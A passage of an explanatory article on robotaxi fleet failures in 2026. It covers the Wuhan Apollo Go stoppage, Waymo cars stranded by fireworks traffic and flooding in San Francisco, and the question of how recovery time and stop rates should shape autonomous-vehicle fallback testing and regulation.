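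These stops were probably deliberate. A July article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. Baidu has not confirmed this. In early September, FintecDaily (2026) reported that the company had still not published the cause or its fixes.

The police reported no injuries, but ifeng describes several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Passengers' accounts of the emergency button differ. One got through to customer service within seconds. Another, quoted in a second ifeng article (2026), said the system cut off each emergency call and reaching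 anyone took more than 20 calls to the customer service line.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a car's on-board system to handle the situation if the car loses its connection or remote assistance.

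If the cars had lost only their connection, their sensors, steering and brakes presumably still worked, so they could have moved to the side of the road. In Smith's terms, stopping in the lane would then fall short of the expected condition. That might still have been tolerable for a single car, because a crew could have collected it quickly. But if a company has ten crews and each needs half an hour per car, a single stopped car waits half an hour, while the last of 100 waits five hours. The time T in the sum R = R_path + r × T therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped, and a company that estimates T from single breakdowns will greatly underestimate the risk when many cars stop at once.

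To test for this, an engineer could cut the connection to every car in a simulated city at once and leave everything on board working. The engineer would count the cars still in live lanes after two minutes, and again after an hour with a realistic number of recovery crews, and should also check whether the roadside has room for all the cars. Baidu has not reported such a test, and without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether its fixes would pass one.

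### Empty batteries: San Francisco, 4 July 2026

After the Fourth of July fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and crews had to tow them. Waymo blamed the congestion. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to clear the cars. It also reports a separate problem, in which two Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody was hurt.

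At first, these cars were stuck in the jam like every other car, and no fallback controller had stopped them. They became worse obstacles as their batteries ran down, because a car without power can't move when the traffic starts moving again.

A drone's autopilot can avoid a similar trap by comparing its remaining charge with the energy it needs to get home. Suppose a robotaxi in a jam has 6 kWh left, uses 2 kW to run its computers and air conditioning, and needs 1 kWh to reach a parking place. It has to leave the queue within two and a half hours. If the queue has no way out, the car has to act before entering it, for example by refusing trips to a crowded event when its charge is low.

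A simulated test would put cars with different charge levels in a jam lasting several hours and fail any that could no longer move at the end. The van test described earlier ended 25 seconds after the fault, far too soon to show a flat battery. Published accounts of the evening do not mention Waymo running a jam test like this.

Two weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

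Waymo reacted earlier when a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, attributes traffic jams to several cars that could not get through the water. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but each remaining car still needs somewhere to go when the street ahead is flooded.

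Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell why a car is standing still. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a video from May 2026 in which two Waymo cars stayed at a traffic light through ten green phases. The driver behind them waited 50 minutes and eventually called the police. The cars might have been waiting for a remote assistant, or their software might have failed. These causes would need different remedies, although the harm to the drivers behind was the same.

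### How often do stops go wrong?

Operators argue that a car should stop when it is unsure, because driving on could be worse than delaying other people needlessly. A wrong decision to cross a dark junction, for example, could kill someone. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars. Another Fortune article (2025) describes an online debate about whether it was wrong to expect the cars to be cautious when a power cut makes human drivers unpredictable.

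The argument is strong when one car stops briefly. It weakens as more cars stop for longer, because the harm then falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. At the March hearing, Waymo said that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That is a large benefit, but crash statistics do not count delays to ambulances. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that similarly found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services.

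Operators can also fairly object that news reports cover the stops that went wrong and leave out those that caused no trouble. The power cut is the only one of these cases with published figures for both stops and cars. The 829 cars averaged 1.9 long stops each, or one per 5.7 hours of operation if all of them were in the area for the full 11 hours. Many were there for less time, so the true rate was higher. Waymo has not published a comparable rate for a normal day, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many of the stops the power cut caused.

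Other figures from that day support Waymo's case. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if each of the 1,593 stops happened during a different crossing, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no two-minute wait. The three emergencies in the fire department's records amount to about one for every 530 stops, which is a minimum because city staff were too busy to record everything. Even a low rate per stop produces harm when a fleet makes 1,593 stops in a day.

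The Wuhan reports say how many cars stopped but not how many were on the road, so they don't provide a rate. Cruise's figure of one collision per 10 million to 100 million miles is an estimate for one fault, and the company did not publish a rate for all its post-collision manoeuvres.

Better data exist, because California requires companies to report stoppage events every quarter, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its routine figures and released those for the power cut as an exception. It argues that a raw count could mislead because only an expert who reviews each stop can determine whether the car needed help. San Francisco responds that city staff and the company should review the records together. The city also wants the number, location and duration of the stops made public. Duration matters most for judging the harm, since a car that drove on after two minutes and one that blocked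 a street for an hour each count as one event. Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.
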